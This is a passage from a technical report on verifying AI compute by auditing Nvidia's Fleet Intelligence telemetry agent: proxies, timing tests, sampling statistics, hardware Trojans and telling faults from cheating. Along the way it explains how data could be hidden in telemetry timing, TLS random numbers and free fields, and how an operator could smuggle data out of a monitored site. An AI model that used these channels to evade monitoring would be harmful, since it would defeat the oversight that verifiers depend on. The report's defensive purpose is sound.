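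The operator may find it easier to compile the code it has reviewed and install that copy instead. The licence allows this, and the operator wouldn't need to explain any mismatch. Nvidia might object, because it could no longer assume that customers run its version. The operator still can't compile the proprietary packages.

A valid digital signature on a download protects users from a hacker who replaces the file, but it doesn't help an operator who suspects Nvidia. Nvidia's *Verify release artifacts* covers the Fleet Intelligence client, a separate program from the agent. Nvidia signs a list of the correct hashes, but the Linux installer checks only that the download matches the list, not that Nvidia signed the list, so users have to check the signature by hand.

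### Comparing reports with a local copy

Nvidia's *Usage* describes an offline mode in which the agent writes its data to local files for a set time instead of sending it. These files are a convenient way to see what a report contains. JSON is the better format for this, because in version 1.2.1 the CSV option produced four files, none of them for attestation.

Offline mode can't show what the agent does online, though. A program designed to deceive could check for a connection and add hidden data only when it finds one. Volkswagen's diesel cars used a similar trick, cutting their emissions when the software detected a laboratory test.

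The operator therefore has to record real reports. The agent encrypts them, but it also lets the operator route its traffic through a proxy, a machine that passes messages on. If the operator installs its own certificate on the server, the proxy can decrypt each report, save a copy, and encrypt it again for Nvidia. Go programs normally accept certificates the machine's owner installed, but the operator should confirm that the agent does.

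The proxy also closes a channel that can't be found by reading the reports. Every encrypted web connection starts with random numbers from the sender, and a malicious agent could hide data in them. Because the proxy opens its own connection to Nvidia, the agent's random numbers never leave the site.

For the comparison itself, the operator can use the agent's local store, which keeps 24 hours of data:

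1. Record everything the agent sends for a day, to every address. Measurements, logs and nonces have separate addresses, and since version 1.3 the server descriptions have had one too.
2. Request the same day's data from the agent's local interface.
3. Match each value in the recorded reports with the local copy.
4. Investigate anything that appears only in the recorded reports.

This test can find extra data but not false readings, since both copies come from the same agent. To test the readings, the operator needs separate instruments, such as a power meter on the rack.

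### Testing the timing

To look for a timing channel, the operator needs to know what normal timing looks like. It can run its own copy of the agent on an identical server that holds no secrets, and record when each report leaves. At one report a minute, a week gives 10,080 timestamps. The operator then records the same data on a server that runs real work, and compares the two sets.

A standard method, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, finds the largest gap between the two distributions. For example, 50% of the clean server's reports and 45% of the working server's might leave within 200 milliseconds of the scheduled time. With 10,080 reports in each set, a gap of more than 2.3 percentage points would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

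A gap can have an innocent explanation, because a busy server is slower than an idle one. The clean server should therefore run a similar workload with worthless data, such as a model of the same size with random weights.

Passing the test proves little, because a competent sender can learn the normal pattern of delays and then choose delays that match it exactly, using encrypted data instead of random chance. If the firmware is the suspected source, the "clean" server may contain the same firmware. The test is still worth running because it takes little effort and will catch a careless sender.

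Retiming messages at the proxy is more reliable than detection, and the operator only has to check that the proxy releases them on time. However, retiming conflicts with Fleet Intelligence's location check. If Nvidia estimates a server's distance from how long its replies take, every millisecond of added delay makes the server look up to 100 kilometres farther away. The two sides could use a separate location message with fixed contents and retime everything else. If a server answers one such message a day and Nvidia can distinguish 100 plausible delays, the timing channel would carry at most 6.6 bits a day per server.

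### Reviewing updates

Each of these results applies to only one version of the software, and Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes show that the reports change often. Version 1.1 added four measurements, version 1.2 added the event identifiers, version 1.3 moved the server descriptions to their own address, and version 1.6 added the agent's check interval to the data it sends.

Customers install new versions of the agent themselves, so they have time to review them. The operator can read the changes in the source, compile the new version, and run it on one server through the recording proxy. The proxy should block any field that isn't on the approved list until someone has examined it. But urgent security fixes arrive the same way, and a long review leaves the servers exposed. Updates to the driver, DCGM and the firmware need the same review, but their source is partly or wholly closed.

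Nvidia can also change the service without updating the customer's software. Version 1.6 made all Fleet Intelligence data available through a public programming interface to customers with the right access. This would also help an operator smuggle data out of a monitored site. The operator could hide the data in its own telemetry, and its staff elsewhere could download the reports from Nvidia, without an accomplice on the network or at Nvidia.

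Old reports also remain a risk. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* gives a default retention period of 365 days. If someone obtained a chip's signing key during that year, they could decode anything hidden in its earlier signatures. Customers can change the period, and a shorter one would reduce this risk as long as Nvidia then deletes the data.

### How many checks are enough

Nobody can compare every reading with a separate instrument, so the operator or the verifier has to check a sample. If a fraction p of all items is bad, one random check misses the problem with probability 1 − p. If n checks are independent, all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one bad item is therefore

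1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Cankaya's figure of 96% for 3,200 replayed answers comes from this formula, as 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰.

| Share of bad items | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad item, the inspector needs about three divided by p checks, where p is the fraction of items that are bad. This number hardly depends on the size of the fleet, so 3,200 checks are about as effective for a million reports as for a billion. If the inspector finds nothing in 3,200 checks, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.1% of the items are bad.

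Whether that is good enough depends on the size of the secret. A fleet of 100,000 GPUs produces 144 million sets of readings a day. If 0.1% of them each held the maximum of 5,887 hidden bits, together they would carry about 850 million bits a day, enough to leak the compressed 70-billion-parameter model in less than three months. Daily checks would very probably catch such a leak in the first few days. But an encryption key fits into a single set of readings, and 3,200 random checks would have only about one chance in 45,000 of picking that set.

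These figures assume that the inspector recognizes every bad item checked. If the inspector recognizes only half of them, p is effectively halved and the number of checks needed doubles. Checks cannot detect data hidden in digits that no instrument can confirm, so sampling works well against false totals but poorly against free fields.

The inspector must also choose items unpredictably. If the agent could predict which minute an inspector would compare with the power meter, it could report accurately only in that minute. The inspector should choose after the reports have been sent, using random numbers that the other side cannot influence.

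### Circuits that inspection can miss

None of the software tests can rule out a hardware Trojan, which is a hidden, malicious change to the chip's circuits. Someone could put it in the original design or add it at the factory.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* points to the best-known example, sabotage by chemical treatment, which Georg Becker, Francesco Regazzoni, Christof Paar and Wayne Burleson described in 2013. Manufacturers add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how it conducts. By changing the dopants in a few existing transistors, the team could fix their outputs at a constant value. They applied this to the design of a random number generator of the kind Intel used, so that an attacker would have to guess far fewer bits. The generator's output still passed the standard statistical tests. If a reporting chip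 used a generator like this, an attacker could work out the signing key.

However, in 2014 Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues showed that an electron microscope can reveal the change by distinguishing the dopants, if engineers first strip the chip down to its contact layer. They estimated that this takes up to 16 times as many images as photographing a metal layer. So "very unlikely to reveal the change" is fair for a routine inspection but too pessimistic for one that looks for this kind of sabotage.

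Ordinary changes to the layout are easier to find. In 2023, Endres Puschner and colleagues compared microscope images of four chips with their design files and found 37 of the 40 small changes that another team had made. The three they missed were all on the most advanced chip, which used 28-nanometre technology. Current AI chips are several generations newer and have tens of billions of transistors or more, so the same work would be slower and less certain. The comparison also requires the manufacturer to share the design files, and it can't find a Trojan that was in the design from the start.

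Functional tests have a similar gap. A University of Michigan team built a chip in 2016 with a tiny added component that stores a little charge each time a particular wire switches. Only a rare, rapid sequence of instructions fills the component, which then gives the attacker control of the processor. A tester who doesn't know the sequence is very unlikely to trigger the component.

Taking a chip apart destroys it, so inspectors have to sample here too. If 1% of an operator's chips had a Trojan, inspecting 299 chips would give a 95% chance of finding at least one with it. If only ten chips out of 100,000 had it, the chance would be 3%. At $4 million for a rack of 72 chips, the 299 destroyed chips would cost about $17 million.

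The way factories make chips could help the inspectors. A factory uses a set of masks, which work like stencils, to print the same pattern onto every chip in a batch. A Trojan in the masks would be in every chip made with them, so p would be one and a few thorough inspections would be enough. To alter only a few chips, an attacker would need a second set of masks, which is expensive and hard to hide from anyone watching the factory. Monitoring production would require the manufacturer's cooperation, and someone would also have to track the chips from the factory to the data centre to prevent a swap.

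Even thorough tests therefore leave some doubt about the chip, so the operator still needs the safeguards around it.

### Malfunction or cheating

Tests will eventually find anomalies, and most will be faults rather than cheating. The release notes for Fleet Intelligence list several bugs that could easily have looked like cheating. One caused duplicate serial numbers for Nvidia's GB200 GPUs, which a verifier might expect if a smuggler had copied a legitimate chip's identity. Another stopped a server from reporting its initial description if even one of its GPUs was not visible to the management software. A third showed GPUs as working despite serious errors.

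An investigator can look for several differences between a fault and a deliberate signal:

- A software bug usually affects many customers who run the same version, and it stops after a fix.
- A hardware fault follows the part. If engineers move the GPU to another server, the fault should move with it.
- A genuine hardware fault often leaves other traces, such as memory errors or high temperatures.
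- A hidden signal may depend on the secret, so it may change or stop when the server holds only worthless data.

None of these is conclusive, because a clever cheater can imitate a fault. The investigator also needs the original evidence, so the operator should save the report, the local copy and the logs before anyone restarts the server. Both sides should keep hashes of them so that neither can change them unnoticed.

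The number of incidents gives further evidence. If a site with 100,000 chips normally has 48 outages a day and they occur independently, it will have 70 or more on only about one day in 600. But outages are not always independent. A cooling failure can stop a whole rack of 72 chips at once, and anyone counting chips would think the site was cheating. The parties should therefore count separate incidents instead of chips.

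One anomaly is rarely enough for an accusation. Suppose 1% of operators cheat, an honest operator has a certain anomaly in 10% of months, and a cheater has it in 90%. An anomaly in one month raises the probability of cheating from 1% to about 8%. Anomalies in three consecutive months raise it to 88%, but only if the months are independent, and a single broken sensor could cause all three. Replacing the sensor after the first month makes any later anomalies much stronger evidence.

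The parties can replace the suspect part and then inspect the site, as they would after too many failed reports, without having to prove intent. The operator should also reinstall reviewed software. If the operator suspects the manufacturer, it should be able to suspend everything except the minimum report during the investigation. In that case, a laboratory that neither side controls should examine the part, because with Fleet Intelligence the company under suspicion is also the one that would normally diagnose the fault.
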